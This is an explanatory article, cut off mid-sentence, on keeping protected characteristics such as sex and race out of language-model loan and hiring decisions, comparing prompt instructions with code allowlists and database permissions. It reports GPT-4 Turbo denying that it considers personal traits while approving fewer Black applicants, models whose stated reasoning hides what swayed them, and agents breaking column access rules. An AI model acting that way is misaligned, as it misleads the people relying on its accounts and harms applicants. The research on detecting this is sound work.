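# Keeping protected characteristics out of AI decisions with code instead of instructions, and what that cannot guarantee

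## What does it mean to keep a protected characteristic out of a decision?

A protected characteristic is a personal attribute, such as race, sex or national origin, that the law forbids as a ground for a given decision. Which attributes count depends on the country and the decision. In US credit decisions, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers race, color, religion, national origin, sex, marital status and age. It also protects people whose income comes from public assistance and people who have exercised their rights under federal consumer credit law. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the main federal agency that enforces the act, lists these grounds in its rule *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026). The European Convention on Human Rights has an open-ended list that includes language, political opinion, property and birth.

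Lenders, insurers, employers and public bodies have long had to keep protected characteristics such as sex from influencing their staff's decisions. They now have to do the same for decisions made by computer programs, and how hard that is depends on the kind of program. The older kind follows rules that a person wrote, such as "refuse if monthly debt payments exceed 40 percent of monthly income". Anyone who can read the rule can see whether it uses sex.

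A learned model is a program whose makers fitted its behaviour to data instead of writing it as rules. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) describes an early case. In the 1980s, a British medical school with far more applicants than places developed a program to sort the applicants. The school fitted the program to its past admission files, so the program picked up which features of an applicant went with admission. Without needing an explicit rule to do so, the program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background, apparently because the people who made the earlier selections had done the same.

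A language model is a learned model, fitted to a very large body of text, that takes in text and produces text in reply. One model can do many jobs, and the user sets the job with an instruction (also called a prompt), which is text describing how the model should behave. Chupilkin (2026), in *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models*, used the same 18 models to assess loan applicants, job candidates and prospective tenants by changing only the text. The loan version gives the model the role of a credit evaluator at a bank, lists facts about an applicant, and asks for a score from 0 (definitely reject) to 100 (definitely approve). The model receives an instruction as text, like the rest of its input. Its response depends on how it was fitted, and the same prompt can produce a different score on a second run.

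A rule layer is ordinary program code that runs before or after the model. It always gives the same result for the same input, and the model cannot alter it. For example, a rule layer can decide which parts of an application the model receives. It can also check that the model's reply is a number between 0 and 100 and discard anything else.

### Direct and indirect discrimination

Direct discrimination means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. For example, a lender discriminates directly if it requires a higher income from women than from men for the same loan. The US legal term for this is disparate treatment.

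Indirect discrimination means using a neutral-looking practice that disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. A lender that turns away all part-time workers may refuse many more women than men, even though it does not consider sex. Zuiderveen Borgesius explains that under European law the lender's intention does not matter, but the lender can defend the practice by showing that it is an appropriate and necessary way to pursue a legitimate aim. In the US, indirect discrimination is called disparate impact, and in 2026 the CFPB ruled out liability for it under the federal credit act.

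### Not supplied, no influence, no unequal outcome

Suppose a lender announces that it keeps sex out of its lending decisions. This could mean that the model never received the applicant's sex. It could mean that sex did not influence the decision by any route, such as a field on the form, a name or a phrase in a letter. Or it could mean that the lender's decisions are no less favorable to women than to men. Each claim needs different evidence: a record of what the model received, an experiment testing whether sex affects its decisions, and a count of decisions by group.

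A protected characteristic can influence a decision even when it is not supplied, because a person's name can signal it. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had seven language models decide which candidates to interview, using 1,336 resumes. In one comparison, where the candidate's name signaled race, four of the models accepted between 3.0 and 3.5 percentage points more candidates when the name was associated with Black people. An employer could delete a "race" field from every application and still get this result, because the name would remain.

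"By any route" needs a limit, or the claim becomes impossible to satisfy. If women in a region earn less than men, partly because their employers discriminate, then sex affects the loan decision through income, which is literally a route. A more useful reading is that the decision would stay the same if the file pointed to a man instead of a woman and the income, debts and amount requested did not change. On that reading, a lender that looks only at income can satisfy "no influence" and still refuse more women than men. The effect of the earnings gap then falls under "no unequal outcome".

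A program can produce unequal outcomes by race even if it never receives race as an input. The best-known example is COMPAS, which some US courts use to predict whether a defendant will commit another crime. Zuiderveen Borgesius recounts how journalists at ProPublica compared its predictions with what defendants went on to do. The predictions were right 61 percent of the time, but the errors differed by race. Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to be labeled higher risk and then not reoffend, while white defendants were much more likely to be labeled low risk and then commit other crimes.

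Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, disputed that this was unfair, and much of the disagreement was about what to measure. Under one standard, a score is fair if people with the same score reoffend at the same rate in each group. Under another, it is fair if its error rates are the same in each group. A score can meet the first standard and fail the second. Suppose a program labels 500 of the 1,000 people in group A as high risk, and 200 of the 1,000 in group B. In both groups, 60 percent of the people labeled high risk reoffend, as do 20 percent of the others, so the label meets the first standard. But of the 600 people in group A who never reoffend, 200 were labeled high risk, or one in three, compared with 80 of 720 in group B, or one in nine. Statisticians have shown that when the underlying rates of reoffending differ between groups, an imperfect score that meets the first standard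 cannot also have equal error rates. A firm that claims "no unequal outcome" therefore has to say which outcome it measured.

"Not supplied" and "no unequal outcome" do not correspond exactly to the absence of direct and indirect discrimination, though *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025) warns that research on fairness often treats them as if they did. A firm that deliberately picks a stand-in for race can commit disparate treatment without supplying race. An unequal outcome is also not unlawful by itself, since the firm may have a sufficient justification for the practice behind it.

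People also talk past one another when they mix up the claims. In November 2019 a customer named Hansson complained on Twitter that the Apple Card had given him a credit limit 20 times higher than his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns and she had the higher credit score. A spokesman for Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card, replied that the algorithm relied solely on creditworthiness and not on factors such as gender, age or race. PYMNTS reported both statements in *Apple, Goldman Cleared Of Unlawful Lending Discrimination Claims*. Both could have been accurate, because Hansson was describing an outcome and the spokesman was describing what went into the decision.

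New York's financial regulator then examined whether the bank had intentionally judged applicants by sex and whether its decisions had led to unequal outcomes among nearly 400,000 New York applicants, according to *NYDFS Vindicates Apple Card in Investigation on Discrimination Claims*. The regulator found no violation. *New York DFS Finds Credit Card Underwriter Not in Violation of ECOA* (2021), a summary by the law firm Goodwin, reports the finding that women and men *with similar credit characteristics* had similar outcomes. This leaves open whether women as a whole received lower limits than men as a whole, which could happen if their credit characteristics differed on average.

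### The loan file and the two designs

Suppose a lender uses a language model to assess personal loans. PYMNTS reported in *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026) that banks already let AI tools score business borrowers and draft loan memos, often without updating their own rules. In this example, each loan file contains the applicant's income, debts, amount requested, postcode, first name and sex, and a letter from the applicant. One applicant, Maria, earns $50,000 a year, pays $500 a month on existing debts and wants to borrow $10,000. She writes in her letter that she needs a car now that she has returned to full-time work after maternity leave.

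The lender's lawyers say that sex must play no part in the decision. Its engineers can send the model the full file with the instruction "do not consider sex", or they can write a short program that deletes the sex field and passes on the rest. The second design is an example of exclusion in code, meaning a rule layer that keeps a protected characteristic from reaching the model.

| Part of the loan file | What the model receives with the instruction | What the model receives with exclusion in code |
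|---|---|---|
| Income | $50,000 a year | $50,000 a year |
| Debts | $500 a month | $500 a month |
| Amount requested | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Postcode | Maria's postcode | Maria's postcode |
| First name | Maria | Maria |
| Sex | Female | Nothing |
| Letter | Full text, with the maternity leave | Full text, with the maternity leave |
| Added sentence | "Do not consider sex" | None |

The instruction cannot satisfy "not supplied", because the text the model receives contains the word "female". It can only achieve "no influence", and only if the model disregards that word.

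Stating an applicant's sex or race can change the score a model gives, which is some reason to worry. Chupilkin's loan prompt is close to Maria's file. It has the same income, debts and loan amount, with a credit score of 680, and it states the applicant's sex, race, age, citizenship and education without telling the model to ignore any of them. With identical finances, women scored 0.53 points higher than men on average, and Black applicants scored 0.94 points higher than white applicants. Sixteen of the 18 models scored women higher. These gaps are small against an average score of about 77 and would matter only for applicants close to the lender's cut-off. But a lender worried about bias against women might not think to check whether the model scores them higher.

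When code removes the sex field, the lender can say more firmly that Maria's sex was not supplied to the model. The program deletes the field from every file, and an auditor can confirm this by reading the code and the record of what it sent. But Maria's name and maternity leave still reach the model, so "not supplied" is true only of the field itself. Computer scientists call leaving the characteristic out "fairness through unawareness". *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) concludes that this approach helps to reduce explicit bias but does not ensure fairness.

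Proxies make it hard to keep a protected characteristic out of a decision. A proxy is a permitted input, or a combination of inputs, that carries information about that characteristic. Maria's first name is a proxy for her sex, and her postcode may be one for her ethnic origin.

To find out whether sex affects the decision, the lender can use a paired test, which runs the same case twice, changing only the signal of a protected characteristic, and compares the results. Arcuschin and colleagues did this with 2,500 synthetic loan applications, where the signal was a sentence about the applicant's religion. One of the models, Claude Sonnet 4, approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. In the pairs where the decision flipped, only 12.4 percent of the model's replies gave religion as a reason, so a lender that read only the explanations would have missed most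 of the effect. In one pair, the model treated the applicant's debts as an insurmountable problem in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other, though the figures were identical.

The two designs need different paired tests. If the model is instructed to ignore sex, the lender can change "female" to "male" in the sex field and see whether the score changes. If code deletes the field, that test is uninformative because the model receives the same text both times. The lender has to change the remaining signals of sex instead, which in Maria's file are her name and the sentence about maternity leave.

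## Why is it not enough to tell the model to ignore the characteristic?

When Maria's lender adds "do not consider sex" to her file, the word "female" stays there, so whether her sex affects the decision depends on how the model responds to the instruction.

A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token from all the text so far, and the program running it picks one. If the lender asks for a yes or no on Maria's loan, the decision depends on the probability of "yes". The model calculates that probability from her income, her debts, the word "female", her letter and the instruction all together. Developers train models to follow instructions, so the instruction usually moves the probability toward what it would have been without the word "female", but it may move it too little or too far. No step in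 the calculation blocks the word or records whether it made a difference.

Asking a model whether it discriminates is not a reliable way to find out. Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo whether it would discriminate in evaluating loan applications. Its answer was that its responses "do not take into account any personal characteristics of individuals". When they gave it mortgage applications that stated the applicant's race, it recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants than for white applicants whose files were otherwise identical.

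So the only way to find out whether an instruction works is to try it. Researchers run paired tests with and without the instruction and compare the gaps. Early experiments were encouraging.

### Early tests with short, simple cases

In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023), Tamkin, Askell and colleagues tested Claude 2.0, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They used a language model to write 70 questions about decisions such as approving a mortgage, granting parole or going on a date. Each question described a person in about a paragraph, and "yes" was always the good outcome for that person. They filled in each question with every combination of nine ages, three genders and five races, which gave 9,450 questions.

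Without an anti-bias instruction, Claude 2.0 favored women, non-binary people and people who were not white, and disfavored people over 60. Tamkin and colleagues scored each group by subtracting the log-odds of a "yes" for a 60-year-old white man from the group's log-odds. Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "yes" to the probability of "no". If the man has a 50 percent chance of a "yes", a score of 1 means someone in the group has a 73 percent chance.

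They then added various sentences to the questions. Two of the most effective additions were a statement that the law forbids discrimination and a longer text that attributed the personal details to a "technical quirk". In the longer text, they asked Claude to imagine the profile without any protected characteristics and decide as it would then, in effect simulating what code would do by removing them. With either addition, the average score fell to about 0.15, which would turn a 50 percent chance into about 54 percent. The new decisions still correlated at about 0.92 with the old ones, so Claude had not narrowed the gaps by giving everyone the same answer.

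This is a good result for instructions, though it covers one model and short descriptions. Tamkin and colleagues noted that longer documents, such as resumes, might change their conclusions. They also found that writing the question in an emotional style made the gaps larger, while writing it as a formal bulleted list made them smaller. The scores varied about as much between styles as between instructions.

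Bowen and colleagues used more realistic files. They made six versions of each of 1,000 real US mortgage applications from 2022, combining two races with three credit scores. GPT-4 Turbo recommended fewer approvals for Black applicants and suggested interest rates that were on average 0.35 percentage points higher than for white applicants. The word "Black" reduced the chance of approval as much as lowering a white applicant's credit score by about 120 points.

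The instruction was a single sentence placed before each question: "You should use no bias in making this decision". With it, the gap in approvals disappeared for applicants with low credit scores as well as high ones. The gap in interest rates shrank by about 60 percent, to 14 basis points, which is about $470 in extra interest in the first year on the average loan of $334,000.

A second wording, which told the model to comply with the "Fair Lending Act" and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, was less effective, removing about 70 percent of the approval gap and 30 percent of the interest gap. A legal reminder had been among the best instructions for Claude 2.0, so a lender cannot assume that wording that worked on one model and task will be the best choice for another.

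The "no bias" sentence also lowered the suggested interest rates for white applicants by about 11 basis points and made the rates slightly less sensitive to credit score, though nobody had asked for either change. One would expect such effects if an instruction shifts the whole calculation instead of removing one input.

Bowen and colleagues tested their instructions only on files that stated the applicant's race. In separate tests, they removed the race field and gave applicants names that most Americans associate with Black or white people. GPT-4 Turbo still recommended approval 1.3 percentage points less often for applicants with names associated with Black people, and recommended interest rates 10 basis points higher for them. They did not test whether the instructions would have closed these gaps.

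### Realistic hiring prompts

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether such instructions still work in prompts closer to what an employer would write. They gave models real resumes with names that signaled race and sex and asked whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt contained one of four anti-bias instructions, from a short reminder of discrimination law to a detailed statement of fair hiring principles. Karvonen and Marks averaged the results over all four.

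In the simple version of the task, the instructions seemed to work. Karvonen and Marks tested four openly available models from Google and the French company Mistral, and found racial gaps of less than 2 percentage points. They then added a company name, a location and a description of the company's culture from its public careers page. With the same instructions, the gap for one model, Mistral Small 24B, rose from 2 to 11 points. Across all models and settings, the gaps reached 12 points, and for some single combinations of model, context and instruction they reached 15. The gaps always favored Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

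Better-known commercial models had the same problem. With a description of Meta in the prompt, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o interviewed Black candidates 6 to 9 percentage points more often when they had to answer only yes or no. Telling the models to reason briefly before answering removed the gap. But when the prompt also told them to accept only candidates in the top 10 percent, the gap came back. (In that last test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet stood in for Claude 4 Sonnet, which rejected nearly everyone.)

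It is not clear why the added detail had this effect. Karvonen and Marks found gaps of about the same size after deleting every phrase about wanting people from all backgrounds from the Meta careers page text, so those phrases probably don't explain it. They also found similar patterns with text from General Motors and Palantir.

The practical problem for an employer is that a company description and a demand for selectivity are ordinary things to put in a hiring prompt. A lawyer might approve an anti-bias instruction after testing it on plain resumes, and a month later a recruiter might add two paragraphs about the company. The earlier test would then be weak evidence of how the system in use behaves. Reading the model's reasoning would not reveal the change either. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 resumes on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision flipped with the candidate's race or sex, and the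 model's reasoning never mentioned either one.

These experiments left out detailed job descriptions, which a real employer would include, and compared only Black with white candidates and men with women. Every prompt in the main comparison included an anti-bias instruction, so the results show how much bias remained in realistic settings despite the instructions, but not how much the instructions may have reduced it.

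### Editing the model's internal representations

Karvonen and Marks also tried a remedy that changes the model's internal calculation. As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, called an activation. Researchers have found that many concepts, including race and sex, correspond roughly to directions in the space of these lists. Activations further one way along the "sex" direction tend to come from texts about men, and those further the other way from texts about women.

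The method has four steps, which they carry out for each layer:

1. Run the model on many short texts about men and many about women, and average the activations for each group.
2. Subtract one average from the other, adjust for how much each number normally varies, and scale the result to length 1. This gives the direction *u*.
3. Measure how far each group's average lies along *u*, and take the midpoint, *b*.
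4. When the model is in use, replace every activation *v* with *v* − (*v*·*u* − *b*)*u*, where *v*·*u* is the distance of *v* along the direction.

Suppose activations average 6 along this direction for men and 2 for women. The edit sets every activation's value along the direction to the midpoint, 4, whoever the text is about. It leaves everything at right angles to the direction unchanged. They did the same for race.

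With these edits, the gaps in the realistic hiring prompts fell below 1 percentage point in most cases and below 2.5 in all. The edits worked even when the only clue to race was membership in a college's alumni group, such as that of Howard University, which is historically Black, or Georgetown, which is mostly white. They did so even though Karvonen and Marks had found the directions using a separate set of synthetic texts. The side effects were small for most models. Scores on a standard test of general knowledge fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 percentage points, and average interview rates changed by at most 1.8 points in settings where the model had not been biased.

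The method requires access to the model's internal numbers, so an employer that rents GPT-4o or Claude over the internet cannot use it. It also does not make the characteristic "not supplied", since the name or the word "female" still enters the model. It does make a claim of "no influence" more plausible across different prompts.

Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, applied a related technique to lending. They gave five open models 197 simulated mortgage applications, each in a Black and a white version. With a full set of financial details, all five models charged the Black applicant more, by 5 to 32 basis points on average. Across models and trials, their edits reduced the gaps by about a third on average and by around 70 percent in the best cases. For a small Mistral model with race stated in the file, the average difference fell from 14 basis points to 3.9,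 while for the smaller of two Llama models from Meta it fell only from 6.5 to 6.1.

A lender would find these edits harder to use. Cook and Kazinnik applied them to only one group's applications at a time, so a lender copying the method would have to know each applicant's race. They also set the strength of each edit to the value that made the measured gap smallest, so the edits might reduce the gap less on new applications.

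Cook and Kazinnik warn against relying on anti-bias instructions, which they think may hide bias without fixing it. They show that race leaves a trace in the models' internal layers, and that the name of a university can activate the same layers. This suggests that an instruction to ignore race leaves the information in place. However, their main experiments did not test an anti-bias instruction, so they do not show that one would fail.

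They did test a different kind of added sentence, which told the Mistral model that it was a white loan officer or a Black loan officer. When the file contained only a credit score and a race, the model charged Black applicants 31 basis points more than white applicants as a "white" officer and 37 basis points less as a "Black" officer. With full financial details, it charged Black applicants more in both roles, by 14 and 7 basis points respectively. The added sentence contained no instruction about how to treat applicants, so a lender that gives its model a persona for an unrelated reason could also change how the model responds to race.

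### Two tests from 2026

In *Can Fairness Be Prompted?*, Rotar, Rampisela and Maistro (2026) studied job and news recommendations by three small open models. They gave each model ten jobs that a person had applied for and asked for five more, referring to the person as "this user", "him", "her" or "them". They measured how much each gendered list overlapped with the neutral one, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for the same titles. They defined unfairness as the difference in overlap between the group with the most and the group with the least.

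One of their instructions told the model to make sure its recommendations were not biased with regard to gender. For Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, this reduced the difference between groups from 0.077 to 0.027. For Google's Gemma 2 9B, the same instruction increased it from 0.061 to 0.180. Two other instructions, one telling the model to be an unbiased recommender and the other telling it to reflect on possible biases, increased the difference in all three models.

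Rotar and colleagues got their best result for age, which they signaled with phrases such as "a college student" or "a senior citizen". Telling Llama to reflect on possible biases reduced the variation between these groups by 74 percent. But the models overcorrected in some of the news recommendations. When told to be fair, they sometimes responded to the word "her" by recommending mainly news about women.

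The most detailed test of instructions in lending used a neighborhood's racial makeup as a proxy instead of stating the applicant's race. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) started with real mortgage applications from 2023 that lenders had refused, all from neighborhoods with a large Black, Hispanic or Asian population. They matched each neighborhood to a mostly white one with a similar income level in the same metropolitan area. They then made a second version of each application, changing only the lines for the percentage of minority residents and the neighborhood's income relative to the area, which could differ slightly. This gave 8,373 pairs from five states.

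They ran every pair through four open models under four conditions, making 267,936 decisions in total. In the first condition, they gave no anti-bias instruction. In the second, they told the model to comply with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and not discriminate. In the third, which was the most explicit, they told it to use only the applicant's finances and not to let neighborhood demographics influence the decision. In the fourth, they gave the model the role of a fair lending examiner and described any influence of neighborhood demographics as illegal. The table shows how much more often each model refused the version from the minority neighborhood, in percentage points, averaged over 15 combinations of state and group.

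| Instruction | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-Open-Finance-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 8.8 | 4.1 | 0.6 |
| Comply with the law | 10.3 | 9.2 | 6.8 | 0.7 |
| Ignore the neighborhood | 5.6 | 8.2 | 4.6 | 0.1 |
| Act as an examiner | 14.1 | 9.7 | 3.8 | 1.8 |

The explicit instruction did best overall, producing the lowest gap for three of the four models. It more than halved the gap for Llama-3.1-8B but still left 5.6 points, and it hardly helped the version of Llama adapted for finance. For Qwen2.5-7B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, the gap rose from 4.1 to 4.6 points. I would not read much into such a small change alone, but the legal instruction raised the same model's gap to 6.8. The examiner role increased the gap for three models, although it might sound to a lender like the strictest of the instructions.

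The instructions also changed the reasons the models gave for refusing applications. For each refusal, a model had to choose from nine reason codes, which are standard labels for why a lender refused. The vaguest is "Other", from which applicants can't learn what to fix or dispute. Agarwal and colleagues looked at pairs where the model refused both versions. Without an instruction, the model used "Other" significantly more for the minority neighborhood in 20 of 60 combinations of model, state and group. This rose to 35 with the legal instruction and 29 with the examiner role, but fell to 15 with the explicit instruction.

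The explicit instruction also led Llama-3.1-8B to cite credit history more often for minority neighborhoods, in 10 of the 15 combinations of state and group. It had not done this without an instruction, and the files contained no information about credit history. A lender that checked only approvals would have seen the gap shrink by half and missed the new difference in the reasons.

These numbers may not apply directly to a bank. The models are small, with 7 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and a bank would probably use a larger one. The files had no credit scores or employment histories, which may have led the models to rely more on the neighborhood. Agarwal and colleagues also used one chat format for all the models instead of the format each developer had used in training. This can change how strongly a model responds to the part of the prompt that held the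 anti-bias instructions, so the instructions might work better, or just differently, in each model's own format.

### Newer models and the direction of the bias

In hiring, recent evidence mostly shows models favoring minorities and women, although some of the worry about instructions assumes that an uninstructed model will discriminate against them. All the gaps that Karvonen and Marks found favored Black and female candidates, and Arcuschin and colleagues found a preference for names associated with Black people in four of seven models.

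The direction of the bias seems to depend on the model, the task and the way the file signals race. Newer models have not simply reversed an older bias. Claude 2.0 already favored people who were not white in 2023, while all eight models that Bowen and colleagues tested on mortgage lending in 2024 suggested higher interest rates for Black applicants. Chupilkin's 18 models gave Black loan applicants slightly higher scores in 2026, but the small models in *Hidden in the Reasons* refused applications from minority neighborhoods more often.

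A reversed gap is still a problem for a lender or employer. If a model selects a woman for an interview and rejects a man with the same resume, it is treating them differently because of sex. Not knowing which group a model favors also makes it harder to write a good instruction, because a sentence meant to protect women could widen a gap that already favors them.

The experiments on decisions don't show how well the newest models follow anti-bias instructions, because the most recent general-purpose models tested were Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 2025. Fujita, Nishiyama and Sakuma (2026) provide some related evidence on later models in *Privacy Disclosure Control Benchmark (PDC-Bench)*. They gave 11 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5, a profile of a person and a limit on what the model could reveal. For example, it could mention the person's country but not the state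 or city. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 5 judged the replies, and both were also among the 11 models tested.

All 11 models broke some of the limits. The average violation rate was 10.0 percent according to one judge and 13.7 percent according to the other. The two figures were 7.9 and 9.6 percent for GPT-5, and 10.7 and 15.2 percent for Claude Sonnet 5. The violation rate depended more on the task than on the model. Under a complete ban on revealing a person's occupation, the rate was 0.2 percent when the task was to recommend productivity habits and 68.7 percent when it was to describe the person's professional background. Many violations were indirect, such as describing a special-education teacher's duties without naming the job.

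The models did much better with race and ethnicity, breaking the limits only 1 to 2 percent of the time. But Fujita and colleagues measured what the models revealed, not what affected their decisions. A model can keep race out of its reply and still decide differently because of it, as Claude 4 Sonnet did in the hiring tests.

### What an instruction is good for

An instruction takes almost no effort to add, and a firm can use one with a commercial model whose internal numbers it cannot see. In the tests on Claude 2.0 and GPT-4 Turbo, a sentence or a short paragraph removed most or all of the measured gap in decisions. An instruction can also cover clues that a simple program would miss, such as the maternity leave in Maria's letter. A lender can delete the sex field and also tell the model to ignore any other sign of the applicant's sex.

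The effect of telling a model to ignore a characteristic varies too much with the model, the wording and the rest of the prompt for a lender to rely on an untested instruction. If the lender runs a paired test on its own files and finds no gap, that result is evidence only about that model with that prompt. The lender would need to repeat the test after switching models, rewording the instruction or adding a paragraph about the company to the prompt.

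Removing a characteristic with code does not depend on how well the model follows instructions. In the mortgage experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, the two versions of each application differed only in the two lines about the neighborhood, and the models always gave the same output for the same text. If a program had deleted those lines, the two versions would have been identical and the gap would have been zero for all four models. In a real loan file, however, the applicant's address could still reveal the neighborhood.

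## How does code keep a characteristic away from the model?

One line of code can delete the sex field from Maria's file, but the lender keeps changing its forms, databases and models, so keeping the field out of every file requires a small system between the lender's records and the model.

### From the loan file to the model

The lender starts by deciding what each field is for and writing the answer down.

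| Field | Class | What the program does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Income, debts, amount requested | Permitted | Sends it to the model |
| Postcode, letter | Permitted for now | Sends it to the model |
| Application number, first name | Administrative | Keeps it for records and correspondence |
| Sex | Protected | Copies it to a separate store for testing |

The model no longer receives Maria's first name, because a name has no bearing on whether she can repay. The postcode and the letter are harder to classify, because the lender's staff think both help in judging a loan, but both can also reveal a protected characteristic.

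The permitted fields make up the allowlist, which is a list of the only data fields that the program may pass to the model. The program drops everything else. In outline, it works like this:

```
ALLOWED   = income, debts, amount, postcode, letter
ADMIN     = application_number, first_name
PROTECTED = sex

for each loan file:
    if the file contains a field that is on none of these lists:
        stop, and report the field to a person
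    save the PROTECTED fields in the test store
    start an empty request
    copy each ALLOWED field from the file into the request
    save the instruction and the request in the log
    score = model(instruction, request)
```

The program starts with an empty request and adds fields to it. If it started with a copy of the whole file and deleted fields, any field the programmer forgot to delete would stay in.

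The lender keeps the sex field because it needs it to count decisions by sex. Whether it may collect the field depends on the country and the type of loan. The program has permission to write to the test store but not to read from it. Only the staff who run the tests can read it.

The log has to contain the exact text sent to the model, including the instruction, not just the file the program built it from. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026), a catalogue of ways to combine language models with rules, recommends storing every answer with its date, model and inputs. An auditor can then replay the decision.

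An unknown field has to stop the program. A programmer in a hurry might instead log a warning and send the request anyway. Handschuh and colleagues call this a "Decorative Check", in which the system computes and records a result that nothing depends on.

### Why list the permitted fields and not the forbidden ones?

Suppose the lender had instead listed the forbidden fields, "sex" and "first name". The marketing team later adds a "title" field to the application form so that letters can begin "Dear Ms" or "Dear Mr". Because the new field is not on the list, the program sends it to the model. No error message appears, and the lender still believes it is withholding the applicant's sex.

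With an allowlist, the title never reaches the model, because nobody has added it to the list. People will make mistakes with either kind of list. Leaving a useful field off an allowlist gives the model less information, and staff will probably notice. But if someone forgets to add a field to a forbidden list, the model receives it and everything seems to work.

The allowlist alone would keep the title from the model. The stop for unknown fields also requires a person to classify the title before lending resumes. However, a harmless new field such as "best time to call" would also halt every application. The lender can avoid most interruptions by running each new version of the form through the program before customers see it.

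An allowlist of field names doesn't restrict what the fields contain. If the lender permits "employment status" and someone later adds the option "on maternity leave", the field name is still allowed, so the new value reaches the model. The program should therefore check values too. It can require income to be a number and employment status to be one of a few approved options, but it cannot check free text such as a letter this way.

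### When the model can search for itself

So far, the lender's program has assembled everything the model reads. An agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a database or an email account, and chooses which one to use next. If the lender gives an agent Maria's application number and lets it look up what it needs, the allowlist no longer determines what the model sees.

The lender could tell the agent which database columns are off limits. Fei, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control*, tested how well this works. They took three standard collections of questions about databases and created job roles with limited access to each database. The prompt listed what the role could use, and the model had to write a database query or refuse. GPT-5 broke the rules in 2.6, 10.5 and 17.8 percent of cases in the three collections, and Claude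 Sonnet 4.5 in 4.9, 7.7 and 13.3 percent. Violations were more common when a question required combining several tables.

Those rates overstate how often a model wrote a query for forbidden data, because they also count cases where the model should have refused but wrote a query that used only permitted columns. On the second collection, GPT-5 mini averaged 194 violations in 1,534 questions, and 69 of those violations involved a real but forbidden column.

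Leaving the forbidden columns out of the database description did not stop models from trying to use them, because a model can produce a likely column name without having seen it. With the columns hidden, one DeepSeek model still tried to use real forbidden columns 245 times on average, down from 495. For GPT-5 mini, the number rose from 69 to 144.

It is more reliable to set the permission in the database itself. The lender gives the agent an account that has no right to use the sex column, and the database rejects any query that includes it. The restriction has to cover filters as well as results, because a query for "all applicants where sex is female" can return a list of application numbers without displaying the sex column. *Policy-Conditioned Constrained Decoding for Column-Level Access Control in Text-to-SQL* (Miyamoto, Xin and Yamana, 2026) therefore labels each column by how a query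 may use it: in the results, in a condition, or only inside a total or an average. The lender's sex column would need the strictest label, "hidden", which bars it from every part of the query.

### Why not use a second model as a judge?

A firm could also ask a second model to check the first. In *SOCpilot*, Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues (2026) built a system to check the plans that language models draft for responding to cyberattacks. They considered putting the policy in the prompt, using a model as a judge, and writing the policy as code.

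Code was chosen because it gives the same result for the same input and records which rule applied. A policy in a prompt leaves no repeatable record of how the system applied it, and its effect can change when the supplier updates the model. A judge model gives a separate verdict, but one that can vary from run to run, so someone has to audit the judge as well.

Their results also show why it helps to have a rule that keeps working when the model changes. They tested two models on 200 real incidents from a financial-sector security team, with and without the same policy text in the prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.6 broke the policy much more often with the text than without it, while GPT-5.2 broke it slightly less often. The code that checked the plans worked the same way for both. A lender that changes supplier can likewise keep its allowlist, which will withhold the same fields from the new model.

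People can also review code before it runs. A lawyer can read the lender's three lists in a minute, and the lender can record who changed them and when. Programs can check the rules too. When Handschuh and colleagues planted structural faults in sets of rules, automatic checks found all of them. When language models reviewed code and prompts with 64 rules, they detected in only 2 or 3 of 10 cases that a rule could never apply.

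Miyamoto and colleagues compared an instruction, a judge and code. They gave models 1,034 database questions with a label for each column, and counted how often the final query broke the policy. The judge was the same model, prompted a second time to permit or deny the query. The code ran as the model wrote each query, and whenever the model was about to write a column name, the code set the probability of every forbidden name to zero. The table shows the percentage of questions that ended in a violation.

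| Model | Instruction only | Instruction and judge | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B | 30.7 | 13.0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 42.4 | 27.0 | 0 |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | 4.8 | 1.4 | 0 |

The judge caught many violations but not all, and it also blocked permitted queries. With the smaller Qwen model, adding the judge reduced the share of questions that ended in a working, permitted query from 50 percent to 28 percent. With the code, the share was 89 percent, because the model went on to write a query it was allowed to run.

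Larger models also need more than an instruction. Claude Opus 4.5 broke the policy on 20.4 percent of these questions with only the instruction. Miyamoto and colleagues could not apply their method to Claude because it requires access to the model's probabilities. The method also covers only basic database queries. An ordinary database permission has neither limitation, but it returns an error message where their method often produces a usable query.

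A different model might make a better judge than the one that wrote the query. Handschuh and colleagues list "Self-Judge" among their failure patterns because a model tends to miss its own errors when it judges its own work. But loan decisions would be harder to judge than database queries, because a forbidden column name is visible in the query, while a model's stated reasons often don't show that sex or religion affected its decision.

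### What the code guarantees

Let *a* be the applicant's sex, and let *x* be everything the model receives: the permitted fields and the instruction. The program never passes *a* to the model, so the decision *D* depends on *x* alone, and we can write it as *f*(*x*). For any two values *a*₁ and *a*₂,

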